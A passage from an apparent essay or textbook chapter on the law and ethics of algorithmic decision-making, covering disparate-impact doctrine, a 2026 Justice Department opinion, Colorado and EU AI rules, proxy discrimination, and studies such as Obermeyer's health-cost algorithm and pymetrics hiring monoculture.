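The exam failed the rule by a wide margin. But the ratio is unstable with so few people. Three more passes among the Black candidates would have raised it to 0.81. The Guidelines therefore tell agencies to consider statistical significance as well. The result also depends on comparing acceptance rates instead of rejection rates. If a model accepts 98% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the rule, even though the model rejects the second group ten times as often.

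New Haven threw out the results, fearing that Black candidates would sue. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city. The Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four, holding that the city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well, which is disparate treatment. An employer may do this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. The bad ratio was not enough, because it satisfied only the first step of such a case. The city had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

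The majority added that an employer may consider, while designing a test, how to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. A company that compares several versions of a model before using any of them therefore faces less legal risk than one that discards a ranking after seeing who ranked highest. The 1991 Act also forbids a company from adjusting a ranking by setting a lower passing score for one race. Courts have not settled how far a company may go in retraining a model to reduce a racial gap.

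### The Justice Department's reading of business necessity

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) criticizes how the federal government has applied the three steps. The Office is the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on law. It wrote the 9 June opinion at the request of the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

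In the Office's view, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumptively job-related, and only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability.

Suppose a shop's screening model favours people who live nearby and therefore selects a smaller share of Black applicants. Under the Guidelines, the shop would have to validate the model, for example with data showing that its scores predict important parts of the work. The Office objects that such a study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. On the Office's reading, the shop could apparently defend the model by saying that people with short commutes are more likely to arrive on time.

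That is close to rational basis review, with two differences. The Act puts the burden of proof on the employer at the second step, which is hard to reconcile with a presumption in the employer's favour. An applicant can also win at the third step, which has no equivalent in rational basis review. But the Office makes that step difficult too. The alternative must work just as well and cost no more, and the applicant loses if either point is reasonably debatable.

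The Office's constitutional argument starts from the rule that a government may not discriminate by race or force others to do so. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than others. If an employer risks liability whenever this happens, the Office argues, the safest course is to adjust decisions until the racial numbers balance, which is itself discrimination by race. A statute that creates such pressure would have to survive strict scrutiny, and the Office thinks it would fail. To keep Title VII constitutional, the Office reads disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, so that an unequal effect creates liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest an improper motive. It takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court had just narrowed part of the Voting Rights Act. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal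 blog, reads the Office's opinion as a call for the Court to "update" *Griggs* in the same way.

*Ricci* is the Office's main example of the pressure. The Office describes New Haven as trapped between two kinds of liability, and draws heavily on a concurrence in which Justice Scalia wrote that disparate-impact law puts a "racial thumb on the scales". No other justice joined that concurrence, and the majority expressly left the constitutional question open. The majority's ruling also weakens the claim that the city was trapped, since the city lost partly because it had little reason to fear a disparate-impact claim over job-related exams. The Office answers in a footnote that the city discarded the results anyway, so the law can distort an employer's behaviour even where no liability exists. This is a fair point about New Haven, but one city's conduct doesn't show how often employers react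 this way.

*Griggs* is also a problem for the Office, because the Court ruled against Duke Power even though the trial court had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that this finding was doubtful, given the company's segregated jobs and when it introduced the tests. The Office may be right about Duke Power, but Congress did not make intent, or a likelihood of intent, one of the three steps when it put disparate impact into the statute 20 years later.

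### The replies

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, law professors at Washington University in St. Louis and Columbia, published a response in November. Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026) summarises their argument that the Office misdescribes how the doctrine works. They say Title VII does not require racial proportionality, since an employer with a very unbalanced workforce wins if its practices are job-related. They add that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that it passes over decades of Supreme Court decisions applying the standard.

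Much of the disagreement is factual and concerns how hard it is to prove that a practice is job-related. An ordinary employer has little reason to hire by quota if it can prove this at reasonable cost, but is tempted to if the proof takes an expensive study that a court may reject anyway. The 34 requirements are the Office's best evidence that proof is this difficult, but they are a better reason to simplify the Guidelines than to excuse employers from proof.

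A group of former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, replied on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they pointed out that since 1964 Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, and these words do not mention motive. They also warned that the Office's reading would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the job's requirements.

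### Whom the opinion binds

The opinion guides the executive branch and has no special authority in court. On 30 June the EEOC rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action and a related section of its compliance manual. Neither contained the four-fifths rule, which is in the Uniform Guidelines. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC had already told staff, in a new enforcement plan in June, to favour disparate-treatment cases, and had decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that AI hiring tools can contain inherent biases.

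Private plaintiffs can still sue, as *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) noted two days after the opinion appeared. An applicant must first file a charge with the EEOC but may go to court even if the agency doesn't act on it. *Mobley v. Workday* is one such private suit over hiring software. States and cities can also enforce their own anti-discrimination laws, some of which go further than Title VII.

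Applicants mainly lose help getting evidence. An applicant rejected by a model sees only their own rejection, but the first step of a case requires selection rates for whole groups. The EEOC can demand those records during an investigation, while a private plaintiff usually has to sue before seeing them.

Other federal statutes set different requirements, so the same feature may need a strong justification in one kind of decision and none in another.

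| Statute | Decisions covered | Liability without intent | What justifies an unequal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | jobs | yes, in the text since 1991 | job-relatedness and business necessity |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | jobs, for people aged 40 and over | yes, *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) | a reasonable factor other than age |
| Fair Housing Act | housing | yes, *Inclusive Communities* (2015) | a valid interest that no less harmful alternative would serve |
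| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | loans | no, under a 2026 federal rule that is being challenged in court | none needed under that rule |
| Title VI | programmes with federal funding | no | none needed |

The Office left age claims out of its opinion, because courts do not treat age as a suspect classification.

In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to withdraw its disparate-impact regulation for housing and leave the matter to the courts. Withdrawal would not undo *Inclusive Communities*, in which the Supreme Court interpreted the Fair Housing Act itself. The Court did stress in that case that a plaintiff must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, and that defendants must have room to explain the valid interest their policies serve. It also warned of "serious constitutional questions" if a statistical disparity alone were enough to establish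 liability. The Office relies on these passages, but the Court offered them as reasons to apply the doctrine carefully and did not require proof of probable intent.

### Colorado's attempt at a law for algorithms

Colorado tried to regulate models directly with Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024. The law required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. It exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

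xAI, the developer of the Grok language model, sued in April 2026 to block the law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six constitutional claims, one of them under the Equal Protection Clause. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) attacked both the duty to prevent unintended disparate impact and the exemption for diversity.

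The attack on the duty is the same argument that the Office of Legal Counsel made about Title VII in June. The argument is that a company liable for disparities will calibrate its model by race until the disparities disappear. The attack on the exemption is based on the text of the law, which itself treated some uses of race as acceptable, so it doesn't depend on predicting how companies will behave. But the exemption covered only Colorado's new duties. A company that used race to favour some job applicants would still have had to defend that use under Title VII.

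No court has ruled on either argument, because Colorado replaced the law before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mostly requires disclosure, and has neither the duty of reasonable care nor the diversity exemption. If a model materially influences a decision against someone, the company must describe the model's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask for a human review, which the company must offer where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors used to generate the output". A company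 that uses a language model might struggle to supply this information.

The new law does not give individuals a new right to sue, but it preserves claims under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination statutes. It divides fault between the developer and the company using the model. Neither can use a contract to shift blame for its own discrimination to the other, except a developer whose customer uses the product in a way it was not meant for.

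Enforcement may start after the law takes effect. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued in April, bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement enacted in the same legislative session. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to make that request. It's unclear how much of the equal-protection challenge can survive, now that Colorado has repealed both of the provisions the Justice Department singled out.

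### The European test

European Union law also distinguishes between treatment and impact. As in Britain, the counterpart of disparate treatment is *direct discrimination*. *Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are "appropriate and necessary". The complainant must establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none.

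*CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015) shows how strictly a court can interpret the word "necessary". An electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read, but at about head height elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this as a legitimate aim but told the Bulgarian court to check whether less harmful methods would work. Even if none did, the Bulgarian court had to weigh the benefit against the harm to residents, including the insult of treating a whole district as suspected thieves.

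Title VII has no equivalent of that last step. An American employer whose practice is job-related wins if nobody can identify an equally effective alternative, however large the disparity, whereas a European company in the same position can still lose if the harm is out of proportion to the benefit. The Office of Legal Counsel's test differs even more from the European one, since a practice can easily be "convenient" without being necessary.

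The EU AI Act adds duties for models used in hiring, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and other high-risk areas. Companies must examine their data for bias, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight. The Act does not replace the discrimination directives or list permitted features. The high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

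Direct discrimination is much harder to justify, although EU law makes more room for distinctions based on age. The leading case on statistics is *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 directive told insurers to stop using sex to set premiums but let member states grant exemptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Court of Justice struck down the exemption with effect from 21 December 2012. Its reasoning was narrower than in *Manhart*. The directive's stated purpose was equal premiums for men and women, and an exemption with no end date could permanently defeat that purpose. The practical result for insurers was much the same, since they could no longer charge young men more for car insurance because of their sex, even with accurate figures showing that young men had more accidents.

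The European Commission then issued guidance on features that correlate with sex. Car insurers may still charge more for a powerful engine, even if men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. They are not allowed to base prices on the driver's height or weight.

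## Is it enough that a feature predicts well?

We can easily see why a powerful engine might lead to more expensive accidents, but models also find features whose connection to the aim is unexplained. *AI creates unintuitive and unconventional groups to make life changing decisions*, from the Oxford Internet Institute, gives the example of job applicants who do worse because they applied using Internet Explorer or Safari. No anti-discrimination statute lists web browsers, so a private employer needs no justification for using this feature unless it has a disparate impact, and a government agency needs only a conceivable reason.

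The fact that a feature predicts well doesn't establish that anyone ought to use it. Suppose our lender finds in its old loans that, among applicants with the same incomes and debts, 9% of those who used one browser defaulted, compared with 6% of those who used another. Nobody at the lender knows why.

### Errors harm people too

The simplest argument for using the browser is that leaving it out leads to more mistakes. The lender would refuse some people who would have repaid, and lend to others who will default and damage their credit. In other settings the errors are worse. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of a child protection agency that screens families for the risk of abuse. Even a small gain in accuracy may mean the agency takes fewer children from their parents.

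They also point out that prediction imposes some discipline. A model weights a feature only to the extent that it predicts a stated target, whereas a committee may choose criteria by intuition and never record its reasons. Their example is Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang's research on American housing assistance. Housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the programme's purpose. Officials who had to train a model would at least have had to state their goal.

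But a model's accuracy on old data may not last. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, describe a system that diagnosed pneumonia from lung scans and seemed to work well in the hospital where its developers trained it. It had learned to tell the hospital's own scans from those made in ambulances, which were stamped PORTABLE. Patients with pneumonia were more likely to arrive by ambulance, so the stamp predicted the disease, but only at that hospital. The browser feature in the lender's model might be similar. Perhaps an advertisement that ran on one kind of phone attracted people who were short of money, and the pattern will vanish when the campaign ends. Testing the model on later applicants would catch some such failures, but only after it had made decisions about people.

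It's also unclear how accurate a model needs to be. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan put a typical deployed model at 0.7 to 0.8 on a measure called AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to have the outcome than to a random person who doesn't. A coin toss scores 0.5. A typical model therefore ranks 20% to 30% of such pairs in the wrong order. A lender can defend such a model by saying that it has to turn some people down anyway, and that the model is better than a loan officer's guess. That defense is weaker for a child welfare agency deciding whether to remove a child, because it could leave the child at home.

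### Accurate about the wrong thing

Even a very accurate model predicts only its target. If the target is a poor match for the aim, a feature's predictive power doesn't justify using it.

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients with complex health needs for a programme of extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and it did not use race as an input.

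It predicted costs well for both groups. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above this cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

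They then trained new models on the same features to predict different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan caution that the health system may have wanted to save money, not to help the sickest patients as the usual account assumes. If so, the target suited the aim, and the objection is to the aim rather than to a mistaken choice of target. An auditor can't tell which aim the health system had by examining the model.

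After the study, the researchers worked with the algorithm's developer on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. In 2024, the federal Department of Health and Human Services applied its non-discrimination rules to tools that support decisions about patients' care. In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, Swisher describes the rule as a response to the problem this algorithm exposed, but notes that the department declined to address proxy discrimination explicitly. Under the rule, health providers must look for tools with inputs that measure race, sex or certain other traits. A provider that did only this could have missed the cost algorithm, because race was not an input.

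### Asking why the feature predicts

Even if the target is right and a borrower's browser predicts default year after year, some people would still want to know why before letting it count against anyone.

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, argue for a legal duty of this kind. They wrote their essay as the opinion of an imaginary court in a city of talking animals, where species counts as race. The police department trains a model on its personnel files, after deleting the species column, to predict how well applicants will perform as officers. The scores correlate with performance, and the department starts hiring almost nobody but carnivores. No one can explain why the model works. The essay gives four past employees as representative of the data:

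| Officer | Group | Model's score | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | herbivore | 100 | 50 |
| Charles | herbivore | 100 | 150 |
| Bert | carnivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | carnivore | 150 | 200 |

The correlation between score and performance is about 0.45, which would please many employers, but the score contains no information beyond the officer's group. The department hires applicants who score at least 120, so it would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is the better officer.

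The imaginary court rules that when a model built by an algorithm has a disparate impact, the employer must explain why its features predict performance. It places this burden on the employer because the employer has the data and chose the model. For example, the department's model favours applicants who like a certain pop song, and the department could defend this with evidence that fast music makes officers exercise more and that fitter officers catch more criminals.

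This goes further than the Uniform Guidelines, which accept a statistical link between a test and job performance. A closer precedent comes from lending. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, issued guidance on when business necessity justified using a variable in a credit score. The guidance required both a statistical link to loan performance and "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness".

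Under Grimmelmann and Westreich's rule, the lender would have to explain the browser only if its model had a disparate impact. A stricter view is that every feature should have a causal link to the outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan test this view with the example of a coach who picks a running team by shoe colour. The only shop in town sells small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and people there with bigger feet run faster. Blue shoes will therefore identify faster runners until the shop changes its stock, but a coach who doesn't know that colour indicates shoe size won't know that this change has broken the rule.

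But a strict causal requirement would exclude too much. Missed payments are among the most widely accepted features in lending, but they are mostly a sign of money trouble, not its cause. Grimmelmann and Westreich avoid this problem by accepting features that share a hidden common cause with the outcome. In their example, liking fast music might be only a sign that an officer is already motivated to exercise. They suggest the department could then try to measure motivation directly.

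If a common cause is enough to justify using a feature, it is easy to make up an explanation for almost any feature. Perhaps people who install their own browser take more care over their affairs, or perhaps they are fussy and get into disputes with lenders. Both explanations sound plausible. An unchecked explanation is hardly better than the conceivable reasons that satisfy rational basis review, so the evidence for it matters more than how sensible it sounds.

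*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two complaints that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* if nobody can follow its rules even when they are available to read. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold. For example, a lender can easily follow a rule that deducts five points for using a certain browser, but may not see why the browser should matter. Better tools for explaining models would help with inscrutability, but they would only describe the deduction more precisely, not explain why it makes sense.

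Selbst and Barocas accept that people can use intuition to recognize features that are obviously good or bad. They argue that people can't use it to judge patterns that are strange but true, and finding such patterns is much of the reason for using machine learning. They would instead examine how the developers built the model, using records of the options the developers rejected and the constraints they faced. For the browser, useful records would show who decided to include it and how much accuracy the model lost without it. If the loss was tiny, the lender has little reason to keep a feature that it can't explain.

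### What people can control

Some features have a clear link to the outcome and still seem unfair. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite Barbara Kiviat's research on car insurance in the United States, where many states limit how much insurers can raise prices in response to events such as the death of a spouse or child. A bereaved customer may be short of money and so more likely to claim after a minor accident. The link is causal and easy to understand, but policymakers there think that people should not pay more because of a misfortune they couldn't prevent.

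Control matters partly because of blame, as in that example, and partly because people need to be able to plan their lives. Someone refused a loan for having too much debt can pay some of it off and apply again, but someone refused because of their country of birth can't change where they were born.

People can switch browsers in a few minutes, but this may not help them if they don't know that their browser counts. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter explains that algorithms sort people into groups by things such as clicking and scrolling behaviour, usually without their knowledge. People can't deliberately change a feature to improve their chances if they don't know it matters, so in practice it is as fixed as a trait they were born with. Wachter therefore argues that anti-discrimination law should protect such groups. It currently does so only where a group maps onto a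 protected one, which Wachter says is rare.

Even if secrecy is the problem, disclosure may not solve it. American lenders must already give reasons when they refuse credit, but as Grimmelmann and Westreich observe, the duty to disclose what lowered a credit score doesn't require the reasons to make sense. A lender could comply by citing the phase of the moon. Applicants could also game a disclosed feature. If a lender announced that it deducts points for using a particular browser, applicants would switch browsers without becoming any more likely to repay, and the feature would stop predicting repayment.

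| Feature | Can the applicant change it? | Would changing it make repayment more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | often | yes |
| Browser | yes, if told | no |
| Recent death in the family | no | does not arise |

Debt is the best of these features on both counts. An applicant who pays off debt to get a better score also becomes a safer borrower, so the lender loses nothing by disclosing that debt matters. Applicants' control over a feature is therefore most valuable when the feature affects the outcome.

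Whether people can control a feature matters less when the decision is about need. The patients in Obermeyer's study mostly couldn't choose whether to have a chronic illness, and that was no reason to ignore the illness when offering them extra care. Most features are also only partly within a person's control. Income, for example, depends on both choices and luck, and a lender can hardly ignore it.

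### What people say is fair

Surveys suggest that ordinary people care about several of these things at once. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 people about a program that helps judges decide whom to release on bail. Respondents considered ten kinds of information from the questionnaire for COMPAS, the risk tool in *Loomis*, including the current charges, the defendant's own criminal record, education, and the criminal records of family and friends. They rated how fair it was to use each kind and judged it on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, reliable, private or under the defendant's control.

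A person's answers about the eight properties predicted with over 85% accuracy whether that person would call a feature fair to use. Respondents often disagreed about which features were fair. They disagreed partly about facts, such as whether a feature causes crime, so better evidence might reduce the disagreement.

The 85% figure doesn't prove that the eight properties produce people's verdicts. Each person supplied both, and someone who already dislikes a feature may then call it irrelevant and unreliable. Bail decisions also affect a person's liberty, and people may be less strict about the features used for loans. *A More Equal Future?* (Simons and Frankel, 2022) argues that in a democracy, the question of which differences between people matter morally is always open to political argument. Opinion surveys can inform that argument, but they show only what people believe, and a majority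 could approve of an unfair feature.

### When every employer uses the same rule

Creel and Hellman defend a surprising view. They argue that a single lender who relies on a pointless feature does the applicant no wrong.

Creel and Hellman ask what "arbitrary" could mean when an algorithm applies the same rule every time. The decision is then neither unpredictable nor free of rules, so the complaint must be that the rule serves the lender's own aims badly. That implies the lender owes it to the applicant to make money efficiently, and it is hard to see why anyone would have such a duty. They allow exceptions, for example in criminal justice, or where an employer has advertised its criteria and people have relied on them. They also agree that rejecting someone for their race is wrong, but not because it is arbitrary, since race can be a useful predictor and still be wrong to use.

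Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan disagree. They think an employer who chose people by the colour of their shoes would fail to respect something that matters a great deal to the applicants. Creel and Hellman answer this sort of objection by pointing out that a lottery also rejects people for reasons unrelated to them, and that most people regard lotteries as fair. That is a good answer up to a point, but a lottery gives the loser a fresh chance next time, whereas a rule about browsers rejects the same people whenever a lender applies it.

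If many employers use the same rule, or different models trained on the same data, one person may lose access to a whole field of work. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification. In their view, an arbitrary rule has none, and even a rule that serves each employer's interests may not have a good enough one.

Bommasani, Bana, Creel and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of exclusion in real data in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They used records from pymetrics, which screened applicants for 156 employers with online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. It stored applicants' results and reused them for 330 days, so when people applied for several jobs, different models usually scored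 them on the same game results. The data cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications from 2018 to 2022.

The models rejected 41.8% of applications. If rejections were independent, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected for all four, but 10% were. Of the 522 people who applied for ten jobs, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected for all ten, which is also more than chance would predict.

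Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere was close to the number expected by chance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from relying on a single vendor. But real applicants differ in ability, and a weak candidate would tend to fail everywhere even if every employer judged separately and well. The experiment largely removed that source of repeated rejection because the invented applicants' résumés were designed to be about equally appealing. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess is due to the shared vendor. The researchers also acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality or of how well the models picked good workers, so we don't know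 whether the rejections were arbitrary.

The models also did not shut anyone out completely. The researchers ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52. But nobody applies for every job. When the simulation limited people to jobs connected with the ones they had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. This supports a weaker version of Creel and Hellman's worry, that some people must search much harder than others to find an opening.

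The study also shows how a feature that looks unrelated to race can trigger the duty that Grimmelmann and Westreich propose. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers checked each job, 10.6% of jobs failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those jobs. Under Grimmelmann and Westreich's test, the employers would have to explain how the games relate to the work.

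Creel and Hellman themselves propose adding randomness. Several models are often equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Suppose one model wrongly rejects Juan, and another, just as accurate, accepts him but wrongly rejects Alice. If ten employers all use the first model, all ten reject Juan. If each employer picks one of the two at random, the probability that all ten reject him is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, and no employer loses any accuracy.

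This works only if equally good models for the same job give different results for people like Juan. The pymetrics simulation can't show whether they do, because its 495 models were for many different jobs. An applicant whom the sales models reject may be better suited to accounting.

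## When does a permitted feature count as a stand-in for a forbidden one?

A lender that can't explain why an applicant's browser predicts default also can't rule out that it does so by revealing something about the applicant's age or race. People suspect the same of zip codes, hobbies and first names. Whether they are right depends partly on the facts and partly on the definition of a *proxy*. Under American constitutional law, the test is whether someone chose the feature because of its effect on a group. Most research definitions instead require a relationship between the feature, the protected characteristic and the outcome, which can exist without anyone intending it.

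### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Around 1970, applicants to the Washington, D.C., police had to pass a test of verbal ability, and Black applicants failed it about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court upheld the test in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) because nobody had shown that racial discrimination played a part in adopting it. Under *Davis*, a neutral rule with an unequal effect violates equal protection only if it also has a discriminatory purpose.

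*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) set out how someone might prove such a purpose. The village, a Chicago suburb where 27 of 64,000 residents were Black, had refused to rezone a site for racially integrated low-cost housing. The Court said judges may consider how unequally a decision affects racial groups, the history of the decision, any departure from the usual procedure or criteria, and what officials said at the time. The challenger only has to show that race was one motivating factor, but the government can still win by proving it would have made the same decision anyway. The challengers lost because the village had applied its ordinary zoning policy.

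The leading case on foreseeable harm concerned jobs in the Massachusetts civil service. Any veteran who passed the entrance exam ranked above every non-veteran, whatever their scores. Helen Feeney got the third-highest mark in a 1973 exam for a post at a mental health centre. This rule put her behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had scored lower. When she sued, men made up over 98% of the state's veterans, largely because the military had never drafted women.

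In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a hiring preference for veterans. It accepted that legislators must have known the rule would hurt women, but held that a discriminatory purpose requires choosing a rule at least partly "because of" such an effect, not merely "in spite of" it. The trial court had found that the legislators wanted to reward veterans, and Feeney did not dispute this.

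The 98% figure describes only the people the rule helped, so it overstates how well veteran status substitutes for sex. Justice Stevens counted the people the rule put at a disadvantage and found 2,954,000 women and 1,867,000 men. If the state's real aim had been to exclude women, the rule's under-inclusion would be less than 2%, because it missed only the few women who were veterans, but its over-inclusion would be 39%, because that share of the people it disadvantaged were men. The majority thought the rule affected too many men to be a pretext for preferring men over women.

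Justice Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that reliable evidence of what legislators intended is seldom available. When a neutral rule has such a severe and foreseeable effect, he would have made the state prove that sex played no part in its adoption. The majority agreed that an inevitable effect can support a strong inference of purpose, but held that the history of the preference rebutted that inference.

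*Feeney* also distinguishes two ways in which a neutral-looking rule can be unlawful. It may classify by sex under another name, or by something neutral that officials chose in order to harm women. Stevens doubted that these were different. When people write a rule, the two usually occur together, as in *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960). Alabama's legislature changed the boundary of Tuskegee from a square to a 28-sided figure, which removed all but four or five of the city's 400 Black voters and none of its white voters. This effect alone was enough to show that the boundary sorted people by race and that the legislature drew it to exclude Black voters.

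### Separating race from party

Most boundaries are less blatant than Tuskegee's. In many states most Black voters support Democrats and most white voters support Republicans, so a legislature that splits a Black neighbourhood can say it was targeting Democrats. Federal courts don't hear complaints that a map favours a party, but they apply strict scrutiny if race was the predominant reason for a district's boundaries. This is harder to prove than what *Arlington Heights* requires, which is that race was one motivating factor. The Supreme Court held in *Cooper v. Harris* (2017) that using race to predict how people will vote still counts as sorting by race, but the challenger first has to show that the mapmakers used race.

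The U.S. Supreme Court decided a dispute of this kind over South Carolina's 2021 map in *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024). It ruled for the state, holding that challengers must "disentangle race and politics". If either could explain a district's shape, the challengers lose. They can separate the two with an alternative map that serves the legislature's political goals just as well but has a better racial balance, because politics wouldn't explain why the legislature rejected such a map. In dissent, Justice Kagan wrote that the decision invites legislators to use race as a proxy for party and then deny it, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court Rules for South Carolina Republicans in Dispute Over Congressional Map* (2024).

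In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this demand to Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which protects the equal opportunity of racial groups to elect representatives of their choice. Voters who challenge a map under Section 2 must now offer an alternative map drawn without using race. It must meet all the state's lawful goals, including its target for seats and the safety of particular incumbents. The challengers must also show that Black and white voters differ in ways that party affiliation cannot explain.

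The Louisiana voters failed on each point. For example, the state wanted to protect the seat of Julia Letlow, a Republican incumbent, but the voters' preferred map would have put her in a district with more than twice as many registered Democrats as registered Republicans.

The majority thought this burden manageable because experts can now generate millions of maps by computer. Kagan answered with a hypothetical state in her dissent, reprinted in Barnett and Blackman's casebook supplement *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). A circular district in the middle of the state is 90% Black and votes Democratic, while the five districts around it are 90% white and vote Republican. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and gives one to each of six new white-majority districts. If its stated goal is to win all six seats for Republicans, no alternative map can meet that goal and keep the circular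 district, so the challengers lose.

Kagan's example shows that a closer correlation can make one feature a statistically better proxy for another while making the proxy harder to prove in court, because fewer alternatives separate the two. If party matched race perfectly, no evidence from voting patterns or maps could tell a racial motive from a partisan one.

Under the same approach, a rejected loan applicant would have to produce another model, built without using race, that predicts default equally well and has a smaller racial gap. This resembles the third step of a disparate-impact case, except that here the alternative is evidence of motive. That evidence is weaker for a loan model than for a district map, because legislators usually know which communities their lines divide, whereas a lender may never have looked for a second model.

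*Callais* gives another example that applies better to models. Suppose a state's own districting algorithm produces many maps with majority-Black districts, and the state rejects every one of them without a legitimate reason. The Court said this would support a strong inference of racial motive, which is all that Section 2 requires. A lender would leave similar evidence if it trained 20 models and kept discarding the ones with smaller racial gaps, even though they were just as accurate and cost no more to run.

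### Proxies in the 2026 credit rule

The CFPB rule that removed disparate impact from federal credit regulation kept a provision on proxies. According to the new official commentary, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits neutral practices only where the criteria function as proxies and someone designed or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a legal blog, warns creditors that regulators will still analyse such criteria as intentional disparate treatment.

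This exception would clearly cover a manager who adds zip code to a loan model in order to turn away Black applicants. It does not apply if a training algorithm picks zip code out of 200 features because it predicts default, since nobody intended anything about race. It probably still wouldn't apply if the manager later noticed the racial gap and kept zip code for profit, "in spite of" the gap. If the manager kept it because of the gap, the word "applied" might bring the case within the exception.

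The commentary does not define "function as proxies". A manager might choose a feature to exclude Black applicants, but the feature might be unrelated to race. It's unclear whether the exception covers that case.

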